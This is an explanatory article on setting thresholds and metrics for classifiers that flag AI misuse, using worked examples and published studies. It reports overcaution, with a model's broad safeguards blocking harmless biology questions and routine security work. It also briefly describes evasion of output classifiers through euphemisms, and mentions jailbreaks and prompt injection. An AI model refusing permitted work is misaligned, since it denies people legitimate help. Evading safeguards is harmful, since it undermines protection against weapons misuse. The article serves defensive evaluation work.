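# Asymmetric cost scoring for classifiers that flag AI misuse and dangerous capabilities

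## What the classifiers decide and how they go wrong

Developers of large AI models use classifiers, which are smaller programs, to check what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier scores how likely each case is to involve serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. It can fail by letting a harmful case through or by stopping a harmless one, and the two failures rarely do the same amount of harm. In asymmetric cost scoring, developers give each kind of failure its own weight when they tune or compare classifiers. The same reasoning applies to tests of whether a model is itself dangerous.

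### From a question to a response

In early July 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model posted screenshots of school-level biology questions that had set off its safeguards. One question was how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, and another was about mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer and a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026).

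Behind such a notice lies a short calculation. The classifier reads the question and returns a number, say 0.30 for the caterpillar (the figure is made up). The developer has already fixed a threshold, say 0.20. Since 0.30 lies above it, the classifier flags the question, which means that the case needs a response of some kind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write this rule as a function for the classifiers that they built at Google DeepMind. In simplified notation, with s(x) for the score of case x and τ for the threshold, it is

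flag(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

When the function returns 1, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing the answer. Training produces the score, but someone has to choose the threshold τ. Lowering it catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

For Fable 5, the response was a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic said in its June 2026 launch announcement that Claude Opus 4.8 would take over most biology and chemistry requests for the time being, and that the safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A block refuses the request outright. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes blocks on attempts to extract a newer model's internal reasoning. Human review has a person decide what to do about the case. A ban closes the user's account. A police referral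 gives the authorities what the developer knows about the user.

Classifiers also differ in what they score. A request classifier scores the model's input. On Opus 5 this includes files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a flag. An output classifier scores the answer alone, while an exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which is hard to spot from the answer alone. A score for an account draws on many exchanges over time. A score for a person estimates whether that person poses a threat, and a score for a model estimates whether it has a dangerous capability.

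### Two classifiers and a million exchanges

In a hypothetical example, two classifiers, A and B, screen the same 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. The base rate, the share of exchanges that are harmful, is 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless exchange that the classifier flags. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful exchange that it does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, and the miss rate is the share that it does not, so the two add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful.

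| | Flag nothing | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 95% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 0 | 95 | 70 |
| Misses | 100 | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 0 | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | undefined | about 1.9% | about 12% |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | about 99.50% | about 99.95% |

Classifier A catches 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 200, yet about 98 of every 100 flags are wrong, a precision of about 2%. This is because half a percent of the 999,900 harmless exchanges is about 5,000 false flags, compared with 95 correct ones. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.5%. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from a test to live traffic if the cases are of the same kind, but precision also depends on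 the base rate.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is an even worse measure. A program that flags nothing is right about every harmless exchange and wrong about 100 harmful ones, which makes it 99.99% accurate. This useless program scores higher than B, and B scores higher than A. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to one, the ranking depends almost entirely on which classifier raises the fewest false alarms, so a developer can't use it to choose between A and B.

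Products on the market have come close to the program that flags nothing, at least for some kinds of request. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared specialised filters with general-purpose models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. LLM Guard, an open-source filter, raised no false alarms on their benign prompts, but it also caught none of the plainly worded harmful requests in nine of eleven categories, including weapons of mass destruction. It did better on some known jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get round a model's safeguards). GPT-4 caught every plainly worded request in the weapons category, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. If that rate held on ordinary traffic, which a benchmark cannot establish, GPT-4 would raise about 15,000 false alarms in the million exchanges.

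A catches 25 more harmful exchanges than B but raises 4,500 more false alarms. Whether A is the better choice depends on the cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms the developer considers as bad as one miss.

Kramár and colleagues gave the same detection prompt to two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested them on cyberattack requests, such as how to carry out an SQL injection (a way of slipping commands into a database), and on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the Equifax breach of 2017 worked. Flash missed 8.58% of the short attack prompts and flagged 14.09% of the harmless lookalikes, while Pro missed 16.01% and flagged 6.71%. Flash therefore let through about half as many attacks but raised about twice as many false alarms on the lookalikes. On short everyday prompts, the false-alarm rates were only 0.3% and 0.2%, so a false-alarm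 rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless prompts were tested.

Calibration describes a classifier's scores before anyone picks a threshold. A classifier is well calibrated if, of the cases it scores at 10%, about 10% are harmful. In the invented population, only 1.9% of A's flags are harmful, so if A were well calibrated, its flagged exchanges would have an average score of about 1.9%, and its threshold would be even lower. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples will usually give much higher scores than that on live traffic, though it may still rank the cases in the right order.

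AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only this ranking. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it cannot be used to choose one. A and B could even be the same classifier at a low and a high threshold, and their AUROC would then be identical.

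### What developers can count

The false-alarm rates of A and B are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several test systems so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had refused 0.38% of live traffic; the new system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues report it as a share of all production traffic. The difference hardly matters when harmful exchanges are this rare. B, for example, flags 0.057% of all exchanges and 0.05% of harmless ones.

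Recall is much harder to observe in use, because reviewers can read what was flagged but the misses are scattered among everything else. B leaves 30 harmful exchanges among the roughly 999,430 it did not flag, so a reviewer sampling those at random would read about 33,000 for each miss found. Developers therefore estimate recall on test sets or pay people to attack the system. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts on the new classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is evidence that the classifiers are strong against those testers, but it does not give a miss rate for real misuse.

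"Flag" can mean either an initial screening result or a final decision. Cunningham and colleagues use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. In a million exchanges, that would be about 100,000 first-stage flags, nearly all on harmless conversations, but users would notice nothing unless the second stage also flagged their exchange.

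The same difficulty is greater when a system can refer cases to people. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence against prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that a model reads. The defence can deny a request or refer it to a reviewer, among other outcomes. Under one convention for sorting these outcomes into "flagged" and "not flagged", a single run had a recall of 94.77% and a false-alarm rate of 11.70%. Under another, the same run had a recall of 0.80% and a false-alarm rate of 1.51%. Neither pair of figures shows that the system sent about 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer. The paper's remedy is to publish the referral rate and the precision of denials beside the usual error counts, which seems easy to do.

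### Why the two mistakes differ in cost

The case for treating misses as far worse is easiest to make in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes capability tests in which Fable 5 appeared able to give a malicious actor abilities they could not find elsewhere. The company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in this field could be catastrophic. The classifier deliberately stops some requests that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Anthropic had said in an earlier post on cybersecurity that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for previous models. The block on the caterpillar question looks like a result of that policy as much as of a faulty program.

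False alarms, however, are much more common, and they interrupt legitimate work. The same post lists debugging, log analysis and installing security patches among the harmless activities that the margin may catch. This work keeps attackers out, so a false alarm can itself reduce safety. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks. In medicine, useful and dangerous work often involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

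The count of false positives leaves out some of the harm to such people. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, and professional work in virology or toxicology lies inside that scope. When a vaccine researcher's request falls back to a weaker model, the classifier has worked as intended under this definition, even though the researcher may be doing nothing wrong.

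Not every miss does serious harm. Access controls, the model's own training and later monitoring back up the classifiers, and an answer that slips through may add nothing to what a textbook already contains. Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate when they chose their thresholds, because they wanted to flag almost no ordinary prompts. This does not imply that one false alarm is worse than one miss. The weights apply to rates, and where harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many people.

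Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August 2026 after spending weeks rewriting the rules for what it should catch. It reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests and said the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests. The announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from more permissive rules.

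## Turning the costs of errors into a threshold

Once a developer has decided how many false alarms one miss is worth, they can calculate the threshold. The calculation starts from a table with a cost for each combination of decision and truth. A false alarm costs C_FA, a miss costs C_miss, and a correct decision costs nothing.

| | Case is harmful | Case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0 | C_FA |
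| Do not flag | C_miss | 0 |

Suppose that a case has probability p of being harmful. If the classifier flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, because the flag is a mistake only if the case is harmless. If the classifier lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FA is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. For a cost ratio r, it is 1/(1 + r). Equal costs give a threshold of 50%. A cost ratio of 180 gives 1/181, or about 0.55%, so a developer with that ratio should flag an exchange that is 99% likely to be harmless. Similarly, Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

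If a miss is as bad as 180 false alarms, classifiers A and B from the invented example are equally good, since A catches 25 more harmful exchanges and raises about 4,500 more false alarms. If A and B are the same classifier at two thresholds, A flags about 4,525 exchanges that B lets through, and 25 of them, or 0.55%, are harmful. Flagging these extra exchanges is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 180 false alarms. A's overall precision of 1.9% doesn't show whether flagging them is worthwhile, because it includes the easier cases that B also catches.

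Elkan's general form allows correct decisions to have costs as well. With C_pass for a harmless case let through and C_catch for a harmful case flagged, it is

threshold = (C_FA − C_pass) / (C_FA − C_pass + C_miss − C_catch).

Each mistake has to cost more than the correct decision for the same kind of case. The costs of correct decisions matter because a flag does not always prevent the harm. If half of all blocked attackers found an equally good answer elsewhere, a correct flag would still cost half as much as a miss. If a miss costs 180 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold would then double to about 1.1%.

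Elkan also advises measuring every cost from the same baseline. A developer who assigns a cost of 1 to the value lost when a harmless answer is blocked, and a benefit of 1 to each harmless answer delivered, counts the same value twice. At a cost ratio of 180, this mistake also raises the threshold to about 1.1%.

Many safeguards use a threshold of 50%, which *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, describes as common practice. For two fine-tuned safeguards in the test, however, a combined measure of precision and recall peaked at a threshold of around 10%. If the score is well calibrated, a threshold of 50% treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and a threshold of 10% treats a miss as nine times as bad. Both ratios are far from what would suit a classifier that flags help with a biological weapon.

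### Expected cost across all traffic

To compare whole classifiers, a developer averages the costs over all cases:

expected cost per case = base rate × C_miss × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × C_FA × false-alarm rate.

The table applies this formula to the million exchanges in the invented example. Each false alarm counts as one unit, and the totals are for all million exchanges.

| Cost ratio | Flag nothing | Classifier B | Classifier A | Flag everything |
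|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 650 | 5,025 | 999,900 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5,250 | 999,900 |
| 180 | 18,000 | 5,900 | 5,900 | 999,900 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 30,500 | 10,000 | 999,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | about 30 million | about 5 million | 999,900 |

Using no classifier has the lowest cost up to a ratio of about 7. B has the lowest cost between 7 and 180, and A between 180 and about 199,000. Above that, the five harmful exchanges that A misses outweigh everything else, and the developer should block all traffic. By this formula, a developer should therefore block nearly all biology questions if a miss is catastrophic enough and the available classifier is not good enough.

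### When the score is not a probability

The rule needs the probability that a case is harmful, but most classifiers return a score that only resembles one. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and its scores are well calibrated on that mixture. A score of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1 that the case is harmful. In live traffic, where harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, the same score means odds of only 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. At a cost ratio of 180, the developer should let an exchange with this score through.

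If misuse becomes ten times as common, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, and the developer should flag the exchange. The best threshold on the raw score falls from 98.2% to 84.7%, even though the classifier and the costs haven't changed. A threshold on the true probability would stay at 0.55%, because that probability takes the base rate into account.

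Elkan proves the general formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. The proof assumes that only the base rate changes, so new harmful cases look like the old ones. This assumption is doubtful for misuse, because a new jailbreak may both increase the number of attacks and change their wording.

Real safety classifiers can be badly calibrated even when they rank cases well. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured the calibration of Qwen3Guard, a specialised safety classifier. They grouped cases by score and averaged the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its cases that were harmful. The average gap was 8.5 percentage points on one set of prompts and 47.4 points on a set of prompt injections. The classifier's AUROC on the prompt injections was 96.8%, so it ranked those cases in nearly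 the right order even though its scores could not be used as probabilities.

Messoudi and Mansar then set limits on the share of unflagged cases that are harmful and looked for thresholds that would meet them. Their six datasets covered document search as well as moderation and security. With simple methods of choosing the threshold, the share exceeded the limit in about half of the settings. With Learn Then Test, which accepts a threshold only if held-out data give strong statistical evidence that the limit holds, the share exceeded it in 7.8%.

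These limits ran from 5% to 50%, on data where roughly half the cases were harmful (or relevant, in the search tasks). They would be meaningless at a base rate of one in 10,000, where a program that flags nothing meets all of them. A useful limit might be 0.005%, half the base rate. To certify that limit with the same statistical test, a developer would need about 46,000 labelled exchanges that the classifier had let through, none of them harmful.

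One remedy is to recalibrate the scores. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* (Yang and Bi, 2025) reviews standard methods that fit a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies on labelled data. It also proposes a version that penalises underestimates of risk more heavily than overestimates. A developer who combined this version with a low cost-based threshold might count the cost of a miss twice.

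The other remedy, described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), is to skip probabilities, try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest cost. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) compares such tuning with a fixed cost-based rule for deciding when a program should hand over a support ticket. Tuned thresholds reduced the modelled cost for all four trained classifiers. The fixed rule handed over every ticket in seven set-ups that used prompted language models, because their confidence scores were too weak to act on. For misuse, the tuning data would also need the same base rate of misuse as live traffic, or weights that correct for the difference.

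### Capping false alarms instead

A developer can avoid specifying a cost ratio by setting a maximum false-alarm rate and then choosing the classifier and threshold with the best recall within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, defends it for medical screening, where anxiety and pain are hard to quantify, so clinicians keep one kind of accuracy above a fixed level.

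Developers can also cap the share of misses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the share of missed attacks as the risk and the share of harmless requests let through as the utility. Capping misses seems more natural for catastrophic misuse. But such a cap applies only to the attacks in the test set, whereas a developer can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

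Either cap implies a cost ratio, whether or not the developer has thought of one. To see this, plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The curve usually rises steeply at first and then flattens, since each further gain in recall costs more false alarms. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that points with the same expected cost lie on straight lines in this plot, with

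slope = C_FA × (1 − base rate) / (C_miss × base rate).

The cheapest threshold is where the curve has this same slope. Moving further along the curve would add false alarms that cost more than the misses they prevent, and stopping earlier would leave cheap catches unmade. Solving for the cost ratio gives

implied cost ratio = (1 − base rate) / (base rate × slope of the curve at the cap).

Between B and A, recall rises by 25 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 0.45 points, so the average slope is about 55.6. Dividing 9,999 by 55.6 gives 180 again. If A and B lie on one smoothly flattening curve, a cap of 0.5% implies a cost ratio above 180, because the curve is flatter there than average, and a cap of 0.05% implies a ratio below 180. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) works in the other direction, solving problems with capped error rates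 by converting them into problems with weighted costs.

The formula also depends on the base rate. If misuse became ten times as common and the curve stayed the same, the stretch between B and A would correspond to a ratio of only 18. A developer who left the cap alone would in effect be treating each miss as about a tenth as serious as before. This is a reason to reconsider a cap whenever the estimated amount of misuse changes, even if false alarms annoy users as much as ever.

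Other ways of setting a threshold also imply cost ratios. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports two thresholds for its guardrail classifiers. One maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. This weights the two rates equally, so the slope is 1. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the implied ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is 9,999. The other threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so it misses nothing in that dataset, however many false alarms result. A single oddly worded attack with a very low score could then determine the threshold applied to everyone.

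Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates for their Gemini probes, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless lookalikes. If we ignore the lookalikes and assume one dataset for each of the other two error types, the slope is 50/5, or 10. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a slope of 10 means that a miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

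Another problem with a cap is that a classifier that exactly meets it on the development data will tend to break it on new data, because the developer chose the classifier for its performance on that first sample. In Huang's simulations, classifiers tuned to catch 95% of cases caught fewer than 95% of new ones on average. Huang's corrections move the threshold so that the target holds either on average or with high probability, but no such method can guarantee the target from a finite sample.

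### Where a cost ratio can come from

There is no record of catastrophic misses from which to calculate C_miss, but a developer could estimate it by multiplying the cost of an attack by how much a miss raises the chance of one. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm costs a user one dollar, a successful attack would cost ten billion dollars, and one harmful answer raises the chance of such an attack by one in a million. A miss then costs 10,000 dollars, and the threshold is about 0.01%. If the increase is instead one in a hundred million, a miss costs 100 dollars and the threshold is about 1%. No data exist to choose between these two increases, so the result depends on a guess, however precise it looks. The estimate still has some value because it shows which guess matters most.

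Experts' answers would still be guesses, but they would come from people who know the field. An interviewer could ask biosecurity specialists how many researchers' questions they would block to stop one dangerous answer, or at what probability of harm they would want a question blocked. The two questions are mathematically equivalent, but people may not answer them consistently. Thresholds of 1% and 0.5% sound close, yet they correspond to blocking 99 and 199 researchers' questions per dangerous answer stopped. The experts have also never had feedback on such judgements, and those who study attacks do not bear the consequences of delayed vaccine research.

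Even if everyone agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about values. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that prostate patients differ in how they weigh the risk of death against the side effects of unnecessary treatment. For misuse, a single cost ratio has to represent both users and potential victims, who are mostly different people.

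Flores and colleagues propose scoring classifiers over a range of plausible cost ratios. Provost and Fawcett similarly keep only the classifiers that are best under some combination of costs and base rate. In the invented example, a developer who believes only that the ratio lies between 1,000 and 10,000 can choose A over B. This seems the most defensible method when it works. But a range from 50 to 10,000 would include the break-even point of 180, so it would not determine which classifier is better. Someone also has to set the ends of the range, and a live classifier still needs one threshold at any moment.

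Past decisions can also suggest a cost ratio. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) chooses thresholds without any stated costs and then calculates the "equivalent" cost that would have justified them. A developer could do the same with old thresholds and check whether the rules for biology and cybersecurity imply very different ratios. This is a useful consistency check but a poor way to find the right ratio. The old threshold may have been a default or a response to complaints, and the calculation needs the base rate and the recall on real misuse, neither of which is well known.

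### Costs in training or afterwards

Besides using the costs to set the threshold, a developer can build them into training by making the classifier's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) much larger for errors on harmful examples. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this can give worse results, even when measured by the weighted loss itself.

They trained image classifiers to recognise conditions in 91,324 chest X-rays and to sort everyday pictures from the CIFAR benchmarks. In each test they gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of the others. They trained one version with these weights and another without them, then adjusted the second version's probabilities to reflect the weights. They ran each test five times. The table gives the average weighted loss on test images, where lower is better.

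| Emphasised class | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration of the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (10 classes) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Except for infiltration, the worst run with weights applied after training beat the best run with weights applied during training. The effect on final decisions was smaller. A measure of correct decisions that uses the same weights rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration. For pneumonia, leaving the costs out of both training and later adjustment did worse than weighted training.

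Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a classifier learns from how it turns that knowledge into an output. If the evidence supports a 10% chance of pneumonia in one X-ray and 50% in another, then with a weight of 99, the outputs that minimise the loss are about 92% and 99%. Learning to tell the two X-rays apart reduces the loss only a little, since a high output works well for both. Neutral training rewards the distinction more, and the developer can apply the costs afterwards.

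The same formula gives a reason for caution about misuse. At a weight of 99, probabilities of 0.1% and 1% become outputs of about 9% and 50%, so weighting stretches differences at the bottom of the scale. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. A misuse classifier with a threshold of 0.55% has to distinguish between probabilities in this range.

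The experiments also involved many classes, while most misuse classifiers have only two, harmful and harmless. Earlier work by three of the four authors on a two-class version of the pneumonia task found effects in the same direction, but they were too small to matter much in practice. The study, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, did not test text classifiers or data that change after training, as they do when attackers adapt. It gives good reason not to assume that weighted training must help, but is only weak evidence that such training harms a misuse classifier.

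When harmful examples are rare, there is another reason to weight them. Elkan notes that a standard method for simplifying decision trees (classifiers built from a series of yes-or-no questions) can reduce the whole tree to one answer, the common class, if the other class is rare enough. Such a tree gives every case the same score, so no threshold can separate harmful cases from harmless ones. When a neural network is trained on small batches, most batches might contain no harmful examples. Giving these examples more weight, or including them more often, can help the classifier learn what they look like.

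Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are, at least for the standard methods he examined, and then applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. Building a cost ratio of 180 into the training data of a classifier that decides at 50% would mean keeping only one harmless example in 180 or dividing the weight of each by 180. Deleting examples discards information about the ordinary requests that cause false alarms. The choice may not matter much in practice. Maloof (2003) found in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* that resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the costs produced classifiers on the same curve of recall against false alarms.

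A developer can also weight rare examples more heavily during training and then correct the scores. Autor and colleagues give the formula, which divides each class's output by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The developer should check the corrected scores against live traffic before applying the cost threshold. Without the correction, a classifier trained with harmful examples weighted 99 to 1 and given a threshold of 1% would flag cases with a probability of harm as low as about 0.01%, as if a miss were as bad as nearly 10,000 false alarms.

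## Comparing metrics that count errors unequally

A metric is a number calculated from test results, used to choose between classifiers or to show outsiders how good one is. A metric for misuse classifiers should reflect the cost ratio and the base rate in live traffic. It should reward accurate probabilities, because the cost-based threshold works only with those. Since nobody knows the cost ratio exactly, the metric should cover the whole range of plausible ratios. It should be stable when the test set contains few harmful examples. No metric in common use meets all five requirements.

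### Expected cost and net benefit

Expected cost uses the cost ratio and the base rate directly. If r is the cost ratio and one false alarm costs one unit, the errors in the million invented exchanges cost 100r if the developer flags nothing, 30r + 500 with B and 5r + 5,000 with A. These totals give the break-even ratios of about 7 and 180 from the earlier table. A has a lower expected cost than flagging nothing only when the ratio is above about 53. At a ratio of 30, B has the lowest expected cost, followed by flagging nothing and then A.

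Medical researchers do the same comparison with net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula, which in the terms used here is

net benefit = base rate × recall − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × w,

where w is the odds at the threshold. For a threshold of 1/(1 + r), the odds are 1/r. Net benefit therefore counts the harmful cases caught and subtracts 1/r for each false alarm. Over a million exchanges, it is 95 − 5,000/r for A and 70 − 500/r for B.

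| Cost ratio | Threshold | Flag nothing | Classifier B | Classifier A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 0 | −30 | −905 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0 | 60 | −5 |
| 180 | 0.55% | 0 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 69.5 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 | about 70 | 94.5 |

The crossing is again at a ratio of 180, because net benefit equals the base rate minus (expected cost / r), which keeps the order of two classifiers the same at any given ratio. Net benefit is easier to interpret. At a ratio of 50, B's net benefit equals that of catching 60 harmful exchanges with no false alarms, while A's is negative. A plot of net benefit against the threshold is called a decision curve.

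Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish this net benefit for the treated from a net benefit for the untreated. For a misuse classifier, the second version counts harmless exchanges delivered and subtracts r for each miss. A scores about 994,900 − 5r and B about 999,400 − 30r, which are also equal at r = 180. A product team might find this version more natural because it is measured in users who got an answer.

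Both measures give misleading results if the developer uses unweighted counts from a test set with an artificial mix of cases. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) deals with medical studies in which researchers set the share of sick patients, and it reweights the cases before calculating net benefit. Without such weights, on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, A would catch 250 more harmful ones than B and raise only 4.5 more false alarms. A would then look better at any ratio above 0.018, even to someone who considered a false alarm 50 times as bad as a miss. Counting each harmless test case 9,999 times raises the break-even ratio back to 180.

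### Why beta is not a cost ratio

Many developers summarise a classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The general form is

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

and β = 1 gives F1. People often describe β as the number of times recall matters more than precision, which makes it tempting to enter the cost ratio there. A developer with a ratio of 20 who did so would choose A, with an F-beta of 0.85 against 0.69 for B. But at that ratio A's errors cost 5,100 and B's cost 1,100.

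Rewriting the formula in counts shows what went wrong:

1/F-beta − 1 = (β² × misses + false alarms) / ((1 + β²) × harmful cases caught).

In F-beta, a miss weighs β² times as much as a false alarm, so β = 20 means a weight of 400. The formula also divides the errors by the number of harmful cases caught, which further favours A because it catches more. The two classifiers have equal F-beta at β = 11, a weight of 121, but equal costs at a weight of 180.

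Even β² is therefore not the cost ratio. Flagging one more case with probability p of being harmful raises F-beta only if p is greater than F-beta/(1 + β²). A developer who tunes the threshold for the highest F-beta thus has an implied cost ratio of

(1 + β²) / F-beta − 1.

At β = 11, both classifiers have an F-beta of about 0.674, and the formula gives a cost ratio of 180. If a developer tunes for F1 and reaches 0.9, the implied ratio is about 1.2, but if the best F1 is only 0.2, it is 9. The implied ratio is therefore higher for poor classifiers than for good ones, although nobody chose to make it so.

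Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, object to F1 because the right ratio differs so much between tasks. Missing ransomware may cost several orders of magnitude more than an analyst's time on a false alarm, while for port scans (checks for open connections to a computer) the two costs may be similar. They propose a cost score that keeps the familiar ingredients:

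cost score = (1/precision − 1) × recall + r × (1 − recall).

For A this is 50 + 0.05r and for B it is 5 + 0.3r, which is the total cost divided by the 100 harmful exchanges. The base rate enters the formula only through precision, so precision has to be measured on data with the same share of misuse as live traffic.

Marwah and colleagues tuned thresholds on five cybersecurity datasets. When errors had unequal costs, tuning with their score reduced costs by 49% on average, and by up to 86%, compared with tuning for F1. Some saving was expected because they judged both methods by the cost that theirs minimises, but the size of the saving is still informative.

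### Metrics based on ranking

AUROC uses neither the cost ratio nor the base rate. If A and B return only a yes or a no, and ties count as half, it is

AUROC = (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2,

or 97.3% for A and 85.0% for B. A is ahead at every cost ratio, including 50, where it is worse than no classifier. AUROC also ignores calibration. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) describes two models of prostate cancer risk, one with an AUROC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, the other with an AUROC of 0.61. A doctor who has to decide on a biopsy can't tell from these figures which model to use.

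The statistician David Hand found in 2009 that AUROC contains a hidden choice of cost ratios. To see it, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. A false alarm then costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, where c is also the best threshold, 1/(1 + r). With π for the base rate, the expected cost per case at this threshold is

R(c) = c × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + (1 − c) × π × miss rate.

If the scores are well calibrated, Hand's result, as Flores and colleagues restate it, is

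AUROC = 1 − average of R(c) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the average runs over values of c drawn from the classifier's own scores. Two classifiers with different scores are thus judged on different mixtures of cost ratios. Hand objected that this leaves it to the model how bad it is to miss a cancer, although the model was trained only to estimate who has one.

At low base rates, the mixture also puts most of its weight on extreme cost ratios. The scores of a calibrated misuse classifier average 0.01% in the invented traffic, so at most a tenth of them can exceed 0.1%, and at least 90% of the weight falls on cost ratios of about 1,000 and above. Those ratios might suit a classifier for biological weapons, but only by coincidence. Flores and colleagues note that rare outcomes are often more costly, but they see no reason in principle why the base rate should set the cost ratio.

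The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate. Developers usually calculate it as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each harmful case in the ranked list. It doesn't include a cost ratio, and its value means little if the test set has an unrepresentative proportion of harmful cases.

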